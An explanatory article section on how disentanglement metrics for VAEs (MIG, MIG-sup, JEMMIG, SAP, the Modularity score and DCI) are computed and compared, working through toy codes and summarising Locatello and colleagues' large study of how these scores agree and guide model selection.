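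MIG and the Modularity score swap places on the packed code. Its first dimension, z_1 = 4s + c, holds 2 bits about size and 2 bits about colour, and the constant dimension holds nothing. MIG's gap is (2 − 0)/2 = 1 for each factor, so the score is 1. For the Modularity score, the values for z_1 are (2, 2) and the template is (2, 0), which gives δ = (2 − 0)²/(2² × 1) = 1 and a score of 0. (The constant dimension would produce 0/0, so one has to leave it out.)

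SAP needs the variances. Size and colour each have a variance of 1.25, so z_1 has a variance of 16 × 1.25 + 1.25 = 21.25. Its covariance is 5 with size and 1.25 with colour. The two R² values are

- size: 5² / (21.25 × 1.25) = 16/17, or about 0.94
- colour: 1.25² / (21.25 × 1.25) = 1/17, or about 0.06

The constant dimension gets 0, so the two R² values are also the gaps, and their average is 0.5. This average is a poor measure of the packing because the two values add up to 1 for any weighted sum of two independent factors. SAP therefore also gives 0.5 to the code (s+c, constant), from which nobody can recover either factor. MIG drops to 0.33 for that code.

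In the rotated code, both dimensions are equally informative about both factors, whether one compares dimensions or factors. All three scores are therefore 0.

Even the separate code does not reach 1 in the last column. A single linear cut can isolate size 0 or size 3 from the rest, but not size 1 or size 2, which lie between other sizes. The best ranking for either of these puts it on the right side of two of the three other sizes, for an AUC of 2/3. The average over the four sizes is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/4 = 0.83. The duplicated and rotated codes get the same score because a linear classifier can undo the rotation. The packed code scores lower on colour, which a linear function of z_1 hardly tracks.

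### Two repairs for MIG

Trained networks do produce packed codes like the one that gets a perfect MIG. *FAVAE* (2019) describes models of simple two-dimensional reaching movements that, with a large β, gathered all the factors in one dimension. These models had a large MIG, and the researchers had to exclude them by hand.

In *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020) proposed a supplement to the mutual information gap called MIG-sup. It divides each mutual information by the factor's entropy, then subtracts the second-highest value from the highest for each code dimension. The score is the average of these differences over the dimensions that carry meaningful information. The four codes get 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same as with the Modularity score, but MIG-sup is stricter. The dimension that mixed two of five factors evenly and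 scored 0.75 on modularity would get 0 on MIG-sup if the two factors have equal entropy. A weakly informative dimension also scores low, even when it relates to only one factor, because MIG-sup doesn't rescale each dimension's values by their maximum.

Li and colleagues recommend plotting MIG against MIG-sup, so that good models appear in the top right corner. On dSprites and Shapes3D, their own model, which learns the code in stages from abstract to detailed, scored clearly higher than its rivals on both metrics, but its lead on the FactorVAE score was smaller. They averaged only the best three of up to five runs for each setting, so the plots show what each method can achieve more than its typical performance.

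Do and Tran put both requirements into one number, JEMMIG (joint entropy minus mutual information gap). For a factor v_k it is

JEMMIG(v_k) = H(z_a, v_k) − I(z_a; v_k) + I(z_b; v_k),

with z_a and z_b as in MIG, and lower values are better. The new term is the joint entropy H(z_a, v_k), the uncertainty about the dimension and the factor taken together. If z_a is an exact copy of the factor, the joint entropy equals the mutual information and the two cancel. Anything else that z_a carries adds to the joint entropy.

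In the packed code, the joint entropy of z_1 and size is 4 bits, because z_1 also determines colour. JEMMIG is therefore 4 − 2 + 0 = 2 bits for size, and it is also 2 bits for colour. The duplicated code also gets 2 bits, from 2 − 2 + 2, so packing and copying score equally badly here. The separate code gets 0 bits and the rotated code gets 4. To get a score between 0 and 1, Do and Tran divide JEMMIG by the sum of H(v_k) and the logarithm of the number of bins.

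JEMMIG has an advantage over MIG-sup and the Modularity score on real photographs, where the labels never cover everything. A dimension that mixes hair colour with an unlabelled property of the background counts as modular under a score that only compares labelled factors. JEMMIG rises in this case because the unlabelled content adds to the joint entropy.

The same term causes trouble with factors that have few values. One FactorVAE on dSprites captured scale and horizontal position about equally well, with normalised gaps of 0.714 and 0.720, but its JEMMIG was 0.342 for scale and 0.291 for position. Do and Tran explain that a smooth code dimension resembles position, which has 32 values, more closely than scale, which has 6.

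### How many bits, and of what

All the scores in bits need an estimate of mutual information, which involves choices that Chen and colleagues had hoped to avoid. They estimated it without bins, using the probability densities that a VAE's encoder returns for each image and full knowledge of which images belong to each factor value, and drew 10,000 samples per value. Their method therefore works only for encoders with known densities and data sets like dSprites. Do and Tran proposed a variant, RMIG, that starts from the images and their labels, so it also works on ordinary photographs.

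Most researchers use bins instead. They divide each dimension's range into equal intervals, count how often each interval occurs with each factor value, and compute the mutual information from the resulting table. Ridgeway and Mozer used 20 bins, as did Locatello and colleagues in their software library, which computes MIG from 10,000 images. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) uses the library's settings. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) also uses them for dSprites, but uses 50 bins for another data set.

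The packed code shows how the number of bins can change the measured information. Its first dimension takes the values 0 to 15, and 20 bins keep all of them apart. Eight bins merge them in pairs, which leaves 2 bits of information about size but only 1 about colour. Four bins still identify size exactly but leave no information about colour.

| Bins | MIG | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
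| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Modularity score goes from the worst possible value to the best even though the code stays the same, because wide bins erase the small differences that encode colour. Very narrow bins cause the opposite error. If every image had its own bin, each dimension would seem to determine every factor.

On trained models the effect seems milder. Do and Tran varied the number of bins on dSprites and found that RMIG was low with few bins and stable above 200. JEMMIG kept rising, since finer bins always add entropy. Neither score's ranking of the models changed, so a fixed number of bins may be good enough for ranking models, though not for comparing values across papers.

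A VAE's encoder returns a mean and a spread for each dimension, so a metric can use either the mean or random samples from that distribution. Chen and colleagues used samples, while Locatello and colleagues used the mean, to be consistent with the other scores in their library. The two choices can give very different results. For example, if a dimension has a mean of s/100 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, a sample from it contains almost no information about size. But the means take four distinct values, and the library fits its bins to each dimension's own range, so it finds the full 2 bits.

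If this nearly dead dimension is added to the separate code, it counts as a rival to the dimension that already encodes the same factor, and the mean-based MIG falls from 1 to 0.5. If the code contains only such dimensions, one for each factor, the mean-based MIG is 1 while the sample-based version is close to 0. Do and Tran found a similar overestimate on dSprites, where the library's MIG was higher than the original for β-VAEs with β between 20 and 50, probably because these models' codes are so noisy.

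Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) proved in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* that dimensions can also be close to independent in the samples while their means depend on each other arbitrarily strongly. In their example, the second dimension's mean is always a tenth of the first's, but heavy noise hides this dependence in the samples. Training methods such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence only in the samples, so a score computed on the means may detect entanglement that training did not penalise.

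The Modularity score is especially sensitive to dimensions that are mostly noise, because it rescales each one to its own maximum and then weights them equally in the average. A dimension with 0.002 bits of information about one factor and none about the others scores a perfect 1. Do and Tran found that the score often rated ordinary VAEs above FactorVAEs, and that using the full distribution instead of the means did not fix this.

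Papers use the name MIG whether the score is computed from means or from samples. The mean is the natural choice if another model will later use the means, as is common. Samples are better for judging how much information the VAE passes to its decoder.

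## 2018: the DCI framework of three separate scores

Eastwood and Williams give separate scores for disentanglement (modularity), completeness (compactness) and informativeness (close to explicitness), together called DCI. All three scores come from one labelled sample. Eastwood and Williams consider the β-VAE score needlessly cumbersome because it requires extra images in which one factor stays fixed.

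SAP also predicts factors from codes, but it uses one dimension at a time. In DCI, each regressor receives the whole code and can combine dimensions. The scores depend on how much each dimension contributes to the prediction.

### Computing the three scores

The calculation has five steps:

1. For each factor, train a regressor to predict its value from the whole code.
2. Read off how much each regressor uses each code dimension. These importances, written R_jk for dimension z_j and factor v_k, fill the factor-code matrix.
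3. For each dimension, measure how evenly its importance spreads over the factors. This gives the disentanglement score.
4. For each factor, measure how evenly the importance spreads over the dimensions. This gives the completeness score.
5. Measure each regressor's error on new images. This gives informativeness.

Step 3 turns a dimension's importances into shares, P_jk = R_jk / Σ_k R_jk, and subtracts their entropy from 1:

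disentanglement of z_j = 1 + Σ_k P_jk log_K P_jk.

The entropy uses a logarithm with base K, the number of factors, so it is 1 when a dimension is equally important for every factor. Such a dimension scores 0, and one that matters for only one factor scores 1. The overall score averages the dimensions' scores, weighting each by the dimension's share of the total importance in the matrix, so an unused dimension has almost no effect.

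Step 4 does the same in the other direction. With Q_jk = R_jk / Σ_j R_jk,

completeness of v_k = 1 + Σ_j Q_jk log_D Q_jk,

where D is the number of code dimensions. The overall score is the plain average over factors.

Eastwood and Williams measure informativeness as the root-mean-square error in predicting a factor, divided by the factor's standard deviation. A perfect regressor scores 0, and one that always predicts the factor's mean scores 1.

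The following matrix for two factors and four dimensions shows how the parts fit together.

| | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 | z_4 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance for size | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Importance for colour | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Disentanglement | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | none | |
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | |

Normalized to sum to 1, the importances of z_1 are 0.75 and 0.25. Their entropy is 0.81 bits, so z_1 scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The third dimension is equally important for both factors and scores 0, but its weight is only 0.1. Overall disentanglement is 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.41, and completeness is the average of the two factors' scores, 0.77 and 0.35, or 0.56.

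Entropy has an advantage over the gap used in SAP and MIG because it takes every dimension into account, not just the best two. Carbonneau and colleagues tested eight-dimensional codes that stored every factor either twice or four times. Both codes scored 0 on SAP and MIG, while completeness with a random forest was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four.

However, the base of the logarithm can make it misleading to compare completeness between codes of different lengths. A factor copied into two equally important dimensions has a completeness of 0.5 in a code with four dimensions but 0.70 in a code with ten, even if the six extra dimensions are unused.

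### An older measure from signal separation

Eastwood and Williams trace the idea of checking both the rows and the columns of a matrix to independent component analysis, which assumes that the observed signals are linear mixtures of independent sources, as when several microphones record several speakers at once. If A is the mixing matrix and W is the learned unmixing matrix, the product P = WA gives how much of each source ends up in each output. Ideally, every row and every column of P has exactly one nonzero entry.

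Yang and Amari (1997), in *Adaptive On-Line Learning Algorithms for Blind Separation*, measured the distance from this ideal as

E = Σ_i (Σ_j |p_ij| / max_k |p_ik| − 1) + Σ_j (Σ_i |p_ij| / max_k |p_kj| − 1).

The first sum grows when an output mixes several sources, and the second grows when a source appears in several outputs, so they play the roles of disentanglement and completeness. The separate code has E = 0. The rotated code, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), gets 1 from each row and each column, for a total of 4, the maximum for two sources. Amari, Cichocki and Yang had already used the same formula as a "performance index" in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*.

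DCI keeps the two sums separate, and it also works when the code has more dimensions than there are factors. The main practical difference is that DCI has to estimate its matrix. In a simulation of linear mixing, A is known and P can be computed by multiplication. No such matrix is known for a neural network that encodes images, so DCI trains regressors to estimate the relation between the code and the factors, and the result depends on the type of regressor.

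### Two hundred thousand teapots

For the first experiment, Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 colour images of a teapot. The five factors, which varied independently and continuously, were azimuth (the horizontal viewing angle, over a full circle), elevation and the amounts of red, green and blue. They compared PCA, a VAE, a β-VAE with β = 6 and InfoGAN, each with ten code dimensions, and used the same network design for the last three. They chose β and the corresponding InfoGAN setting by weighing image quality against how disentangled the traversals looked, so the numerical comparison depended partly on visual judgement.

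They used two kinds of regressor:

- A lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. After rescaling all variables to unit variance, Eastwood and Williams took the size of each weight as the importance.
- A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case ten, and can follow nonlinear relations. The importance of a dimension depends on how often the trees split on it.

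They chose the lasso's penalty and the depth of the trees to minimise the error on a validation set. In the table, lower errors are better.

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
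| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Switching from the lasso to the forest raises every disentanglement score by at least 0.16, although the codes are the same. It also reverses the order of the VAE and the β-VAE on all three measures. The VAE is slightly better on disentanglement and completeness with the lasso, and the β-VAE is better with the forest. Prediction error shows the opposite pattern. Most of these differences are 0.01 to 0.04, and the table has no error margins, so neither model is clearly better.

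InfoGAN's change is larger. Its prediction error is by far the lowest with the lasso, but with the forest it is higher than that of both VAEs. Plots of the codes show that InfoGAN's dimensions follow elevation and the three colours in nearly straight lines, which suits a linear regressor. The VAEs' codes hold at least as much information about the factors, but extracting it takes a nonlinear regressor.

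Azimuth, the only circular factor, accounts for much of the disagreement. InfoGAN spread it over three dimensions, two of which resembled a sine and a cosine. With the lasso, the β-VAE's completeness for azimuth was only 0.14, compared with 0.54 for the VAE, which was enough to put the β-VAE behind on overall completeness. Averaged over the other four factors, the published scores put the β-VAE ahead on completeness with both regressors, by 0.71 to 0.65 with the lasso and 0.88 to 0.83 with the forest.

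The weighting also affects PCA's score. With the lasso, one of PCA's ten dimensions had a perfect disentanglement score but contributed little to any prediction. An unweighted average over the ten dimensions would be 0.39 instead of 0.29.

Eastwood and Williams also tested the regressors on combinations left out of the training data, roughly red teapots seen from above. With the forest, the error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 for the VAE and from 0.10 to 0.16 for the β-VAE, but from 0.13 to 0.31 for InfoGAN. InfoGAN had the highest disentanglement and completeness, yet it did worse on new combinations than either VAE, although handling new combinations is a main reason for wanting a disentangled code. This is one experiment with one held-out region, and the regressor may be partly responsible.

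### The four codes

The first two score columns below assume a random forest that divides importance evenly between equally useful dimensions. The error columns assume a linear regressor with a negligible penalty and trees deep enough to separate all sixteen combinations.

| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Error, linear | Error, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (s, c) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
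| Duplicated (s, s, c, c) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Packed (4s+c, constant) | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Rotated (s+c, s−c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disentanglement and completeness together distinguish the four codes, which none of the earlier scores can do alone. MIG paired with MIG-sup also distinguishes them, but gives the duplicated code 0 for compactness, as if its factors were spread over all four dimensions.

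The duplicated code's completeness of 0.5 depends on the forest using both copies. A lasso need not use both, because its penalty depends only on the total size of the weights. Putting the whole weight on one copy gives the same penalty and the same prediction as dividing it. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, proved that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many, and gave an example in which two algorithms identified different variables as important. If the lasso picks one copy of each factor, completeness rises from 0.5 to 1, while disentanglement stays at 1. Other solutions give completeness values anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

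This happened in the tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, where the code with four copies of every factor still had a completeness of 1.0 under the lasso. Tibshirani also showed that the solution is almost always unique when the variables are continuous, as they are in most learned codes. But when two dimensions are nearly identical, tiny differences between them can still determine how the lasso divides the weight.

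For the packed code, the disentanglement score depends on how one scales the importances. A forest's importances add up to 1 for each factor, so the first dimension gets 1 for size and 1 for colour, and its disentanglement is 0. The lasso weights in the original paper are not scaled this way. Without a penalty, they are 0.97 for size and 0.24 for colour, which become shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and give a disentanglement of 0.28.

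A stronger penalty makes this worse. It subtracts the same amount from both weights, so a penalty of 0.2 raises the score to 0.70, and one of 0.25 removes colour and raises it to 1. Choosing the penalty by validation error, as Eastwood and Williams did, prevents this here. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that the lasso's penalty coefficient strongly affected its DCI scores. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), a later extension of the framework, defines the importances so that they add up to 1 for each factor, whatever the regressor. This gives the packed code a score of 0 with a lasso as well, though a factor that the regressor can barely predict then counts as much as one it predicts perfectly.

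Eastwood and Williams warn that informativeness overlaps with disentanglement when the regressor is weak, so they consider the random forest's error the better measure of how much information a code contains. The packed code shows this overlap. Its linear error is 0.24 for size and 0.97 for colour, so the mixing affects the informativeness score as well as the disentanglement score. With trees, the error is 0 and the overlap disappears.

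Eastwood and Williams also caution that for some data, such as a linear mixture of independent Gaussian factors, no method can recover the factors except up to an arbitrary rotation. Disentanglement and completeness then depend on which rotation the model happened to learn, and only informativeness remains meaningful. They decided against using the true factors to rotate the code back before scoring it, because a model in use would not have access to those factors.

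### The regressor as part of the score

The teapot results changed moderately with the regressor, but results in later experiments changed much more. Eastwood and colleagues computed disentanglement scores for the photographs in MPI3D with three regressors: a neural network, a linear model on random nonlinear features of the code, and a random forest. One of the codes they scored was the raw pixels.

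| Code | Neural network | Random features | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

With the forest, raw pixels score more than twice as high on disentanglement as the β-VAE's code. One likely reason is that a forest can split on any of thousands of pixels, so it seldom has to use the same one for two factors. The regressors also differ in how importance is measured, because the forest has a built-in measure and the other two needed an external one. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure strongly influences disentanglement and completeness.

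A regressor with no predictive power can still produce respectable disentanglement and completeness scores. When Carbonneau and colleagues gave pure noise to the lasso version, both scores came out above 0.3. The lasso had learned a few accidental weights, and the formulas compare weights without accounting for prediction accuracy. The two scores are therefore hard to interpret without the prediction error, which is an argument for reporting all three.

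Carbonneau and colleagues judged DCI with a random forest to be the best all-round metric in their review, though also by far the slowest. It handles nonlinear relations, needs no bins and works when some factors are unmeasured. They warn that a poorly tuned forest overfits, which makes the modularity and compactness scores too low.

Many researchers now use neither of the original regressors. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) describes an implementation with gradient boosted trees, which are trained one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. It uses the default settings of a standard software package, with 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for video and other sequences, also uses gradient boosted trees for all three scores. In *Who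 Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues reviewed work on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning and found the disentanglement score among the three most common metrics. Papers often call this score simply "DCI", which doesn't specify which of the three scores or which regressor they used.

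## 2018 to 2020: a study of over 12,000 models finds that the scores rank them differently

By 2020, a researcher could score the same code in more than a dozen ways. The table below shows the results for the four example codes from the earlier sections. Higher is better, except in the last three rows.

| Score | Separate (s, c) | Duplicated (s, s, c, c) | Packed (4s+c, constant) | Rotated (s+c, s−c) |
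|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 protocol | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| β-VAE score | 1 | 1 | about 1 | 0.5 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IRS | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| SAP | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MIG-sup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Modularity score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explicitness score | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
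| JEMMIG (bits) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| DCI error, linear | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| DCI error, trees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every score ranks the separate code first or joint first. Every score except explicitness and the two DCI errors also ranks the rotated code last or joint last. The scores disagree about the two codes in the middle. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness rank the packed code above the duplicated one, while the FactorVAE score, IRS, MIG-sup, the Modularity score and DCI disentanglement rank the duplicated one higher. On these four codes, the rank correlation between MIG and DCI disentanglement is exactly 0.

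How much this matters in practice depends on how often trained networks produce duplicated or packed codes. In a pool of 40 separate, 40 rotated, 10 duplicated and 10 packed codes, the rank correlation between MIG and DCI disentanglement would be 0.6. Without the duplicated and packed codes, it would be 1. Two scores can therefore measure different properties and still agree well on the models people train.

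### Fourteen thousand models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) planned a neutral benchmark of training methods and scores, but their results led them to question several of the field's assumptions in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They compared six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, the two versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the amount of information the code may carry during training. For each method, they chose six regularisation strengths (set by β in β-VAE, for example) and trained a model at each strength from each of 50 random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and other random choices. This gave 6 × 6 × 50 = 1,800 models per data set.

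The first version of the study used seven data sets: dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB and three variants of dSprites that Locatello and colleagues made. Color-dSprites gives the shape a random colour, Noisy-dSprites fills the background with noise, and Scream-dSprites puts the shape on a random patch of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. Seven data sets should give 12,600 models, but one of the researchers reports 12,800 in a summary, *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019). In the 2020 version, Locatello and colleagues added MPI3D as an eighth data set and IRS as a seventh score, and the total rose to over 14,000 models. Training them all again would take one graphics processor nearly three years, so the group released more than 10,000 of the models with its software library.

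Apart from the method, its strength and the seed, every model had the same design: one convolutional network, ten code dimensions, batches of 64 images and 300,000 training steps. Locatello and colleagues fixed these choices before seeing any results. The shared design makes the methods comparable, but some ran under conditions their inventors had not used. The original β-TCVAE experiments, for example, used batches of 2,048 images.

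The library also computes some of the scores differently from their original definitions. It treats every factor as a set of categories, because fitting a line to a factor such as shape makes no sense. Its version of SAP therefore trains a linear support vector machine (SVM) for each pair of factor and dimension, instead of using R² as in the table above. Its version of DCI predicts the categories with gradient boosted trees.

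The same paper also proves an impossibility theorem. If two or more independent factors have a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every factor but the joint distribution stays the same. The distribution of the images then stays the same too. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot distinguish the factors from these mixtures, and it needs assumptions about the models and the data to favor a disentangled code.

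Real images may have structure that suits a method's built-in assumptions, so the theorem does not determine how well the six methods work in practice.

### How far the scores agree

For each data set, Locatello and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between each pair of scores across the trained models. On dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, all the scores correlated strongly except the Modularity score and, in part, IRS. On the other data sets, the correlations were mild. On most data sets, the β-VAE score correlated particularly strongly with the FactorVAE score, as did MIG with DCI disentanglement.

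The first pair is unsurprising, since both scores fix a factor and then test whether it can be identified from what stays constant in the code. The second pair had zero correlation on the example codes, and Locatello and colleagues suggest why the result differs for trained models. Their models more often had separate codes (one dimension per factor) or rotated codes (several dimensions that each mix several factors) than duplicated codes (one factor spread over several dimensions of its own), and the scores agree about separate and rotated codes.

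The low correlation of IRS is harder to explain. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores test whether a dimension stays constant when its factor does, while IRS tests whether a dimension stays constant when the other factors change. If the factors are independent, as they are in these data sets, the two requirements are equivalent in theory. Locatello and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference comes from the way IRS is calculated. Unlike the other two scores, IRS depends on the largest change in a dimension instead of an average.

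Two scores with a Kendall's coefficient of 0.8, a strong correlation, still put one pair of models in ten in opposite orders. Correlated scores may therefore select different models, as Carbonneau and colleagues note. A later ranking test with 36 models examined this more closely.

Locatello and colleagues give an example of such a reversal, from two models trained on Shapes3D:

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
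|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE model's MIG score is twice that of the DIP-VAE-I model, but the DIP-VAE-I model has a clearly higher DCI disentanglement score. Locatello and colleagues looked at the latent traversals and found the two models about equally disentangled. If anything, they preferred the DIP-VAE-I model, because three dimensions of the FactorVAE model still mixed factors slightly. For example, changing one of them also slightly changed the object's shape.

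The DIP-VAE-I model may resemble the duplicated code. Shapes3D has six factors and the code has ten dimensions, and Kumar and colleagues had explained that DIP-VAE-I pushes every dimension to stay active. If the spare dimensions repeat factors that other dimensions carry, MIG falls but DCI disentanglement does not. DCI completeness would test this explanation, but Locatello and colleagues do not report it for the two models.

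Two models out of 1,800 do not show how common such reversals are. Locatello and colleagues say one can find similar examples for other pairs of scores by searching for models on which the scores differ a lot, so these two models are probably extreme cases. But researchers comparing two new methods often have only a few models, and a reversal like this one would change which method appears better.

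### Separating the matrix from the aggregation

MIG and DCI disentanglement differ in both their factor-code matrix and their aggregation. To find out which difference matters, Locatello and colleagues combined three matrices (mutual information, tree importances and the accuracies of SAP's linear classifiers) with the aggregations of MIG, SAP, the Modularity score and the two DCI scores.

When the matrix is the same, the rankings group by the property that each aggregation measures. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness, which all measure compactness, always correlated strongly with one another. DCI disentanglement, which measures modularity, consistently correlated less with MIG and SAP. The Modularity score's correlation with the others varied widely depending on the matrix.

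MIG and DCI disentanglement agree closely in their usual forms, where each score uses its own matrix, but MIG is closer to SAP when the scores are computed from the same matrix. MIG's matrix of mutual information and DCI's matrix of tree importances tend to have their largest entries in the same places. SAP's matrix has a long tail of smaller entries, which Locatello and colleagues attribute to accidental correlations and to problems in fitting many one-dimensional classifiers. The usual correlations between scores therefore partly reflect how similar their matrices are, and a high correlation is weak evidence that two scores measure the same property.

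The next table shows how much the choice of matrix alone can change the scores for the packed code. It gives the result of each aggregation on two matrices, one using mutual information and the other using R². Like SAP's classifiers, R² assumes a linear relation.

| Aggregation | Mutual information | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best two dimensions (MIG, SAP) | 1 | 0.5 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 1 |
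| DCI disentanglement | 0 | 0.68 |
| Modularity score | 0 | 0.996 |

For the first dimension, the entries for size and colour are equal in the first matrix but 16/17 and 1/17 in the second, the R² matrix. Rules that penalise a dimension for encoding more than one factor therefore give hardly any penalty in the second matrix. The Modularity score, for example, squares the ratio of the smaller entry to the larger, which is only 1/16 in that matrix. The compactness rules are less affected because the unused second dimension scores 0 in both matrices.

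The trained models showed a similar pattern. When Locatello and colleagues kept the aggregation but changed the matrix, the ranking of the models generally changed, and the size of the change depended on the data set. The aggregations of MIG and SAP were more robust to changing the matrix than those of DCI disentanglement and the Modularity score.

They also developed a way to see which factors a matrix treats as entangled:

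1. Draw a point for every factor and every code dimension, and connect each factor to each dimension with a line whose weight is the matrix entry.
2. Choose a threshold and delete all lines with a lower weight.
3. Record which factors are still connected to each other through a shared dimension.
4. Repeat this for other thresholds and note where each pair of factors separates.

In the small matrix from the DCI section, the first dimension has an importance of 0.9 for size and 0.3 for colour. With a threshold of 0.2, both lines remain and the two factors form one group. Above 0.3, the line from colour to the first dimension disappears. Colour is then connected only to the second dimension, where its importance is 0.6, so size and colour belong to separate groups. If two factors stay in one group up to a high threshold, they share a dimension that is highly important for both.

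For the Shapes3D model with the best DCI disentanglement, the matrix of tree importances showed object colour and object size as the more entangled factors, while the matrix of mutual information showed viewing angle and wall colour. Both matrices still made it easy to tell a good model from an average or poor one. On dSprites and Color-dSprites, some pairs of factors were entangled in both matrices, so those factors are probably hard to separate. On the other data sets, the matrices often differed on which factors were entangled. A researcher trying to find out what is wrong with a model may therefore get different answers from two matrices that give similar overall ratings of it.

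Locatello and colleagues conclude that the scores measure different concepts that usually correlate in practice. In one sentence of their closing summary they write the opposite, apparently because they left out a "not". They recommend the DCI aggregation, with tree importances or mutual information as the matrix, and ideally with both. Using both makes sense because, in their results, the DCI disentanglement rule was among the more sensitive to the choice of matrix. They also ask anyone who proposes a new score to describe exactly how they estimate the matrix, how many samples the estimate needs, and whether it treats factors with few values differently from factors with many.

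### Choosing a model

The study also tested whether the scores support the comparisons people use them for, such as whether a new training method is better than an old one. For each data set and score, Locatello and colleagues compared the range of values each method reached across all its strengths and seeds. The ranges overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. On Cars3D, a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

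The study measured how well the training method alone predicts a model's score. In the first version, the method explained 37% of the variance, averaged over scores and data sets. The method and the regularisation strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the random seed. The text of the 2020 version repeats these figures, but its tables, which include the score IRS and the data set MPI3D, average about 43% and 64%.

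The averages hide large differences between scores and between data sets. According to the 2020 tables, the method explained 1% of the variance in the β-VAE score on Cars3D and 90% on Scream-dSprites. Averaged over the eight data sets, method and strength together explained the following shares:

| Score | Variance explained by method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | 90% | 10% |
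| DCI disentanglement | 74% | 26% |
| MIG | 63% | 37% |
| β-VAE score | 62% | 38% |
| FactorVAE score | 60% | 40% |
| Modularity score | 54% | 46% |
| SAP | 47% | 53% |

Runs that differ only in their seed usually get similar IRS values, even when their other scores differ widely. IRS may have little noise, or it may respond mostly to some general effect of the penalty, such as how far the code spreads out, and less to which factors a run has separated. Its weak correlation with the other scores fits the second explanation better. DIP-VAE-I also got consistently lower IRS values than the other methods, though it was comparable to them on every other score.

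More than half of the variance in SAP scores comes from the random seed, so a paper that reports SAP for one run per method reveals little about the methods.

Since the scores need labels, Locatello and colleagues argue that nobody should use them to tune a method that is supposed to work without labels. A fair comparison would then be with methods that use the same labels in training. One alternative is to tune on a labelled data set such as dSprites and transfer the best setting to new data. They tested this as follows:

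1. Pick a random seed, score and data set, and find the method and strength with the highest value.
2. Train that setting with another seed and compare it with a randomly chosen setting.
3. Judge the comparison by the same score or a different one, on the same data set or a different one.

They had already trained every model, so step 2 only required looking up the results. Over 10,000 trials, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random one this often:

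| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

A coin toss would win about half the time. Changing only the score reduces the advantage over a coin toss from 32 percentage points to 12, almost as large a drop as changing only the data set causes. Changing both leaves less than 3 points. The first version, with six scores and seven data sets, had similar figures: 80.7% with nothing changed, 62.6% with a different score, 59.3% with different data and 54.9% with both different.

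So although the scores correlate strongly on some data sets, this helps only modestly when a setting is selected by MIG and then judged by SAP. Part of the loss comes from the test's design, which selects the setting from a single run each time and so often picks one that scored well by chance. This also explains why the success rate stays well below 100% when only the seed changes. Averaging over several seeds before choosing would presumably help.

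Good settings transferred reliably only between the dSprites and Color-dSprites data sets, which differ only in the colour of the shape. Locatello and colleagues also tried to choose models using quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the size of the penalty and the dependence between code dimensions. These sometimes correlated with the scores, but without a clear pattern. Later work on ranking models without labels tried other approaches.

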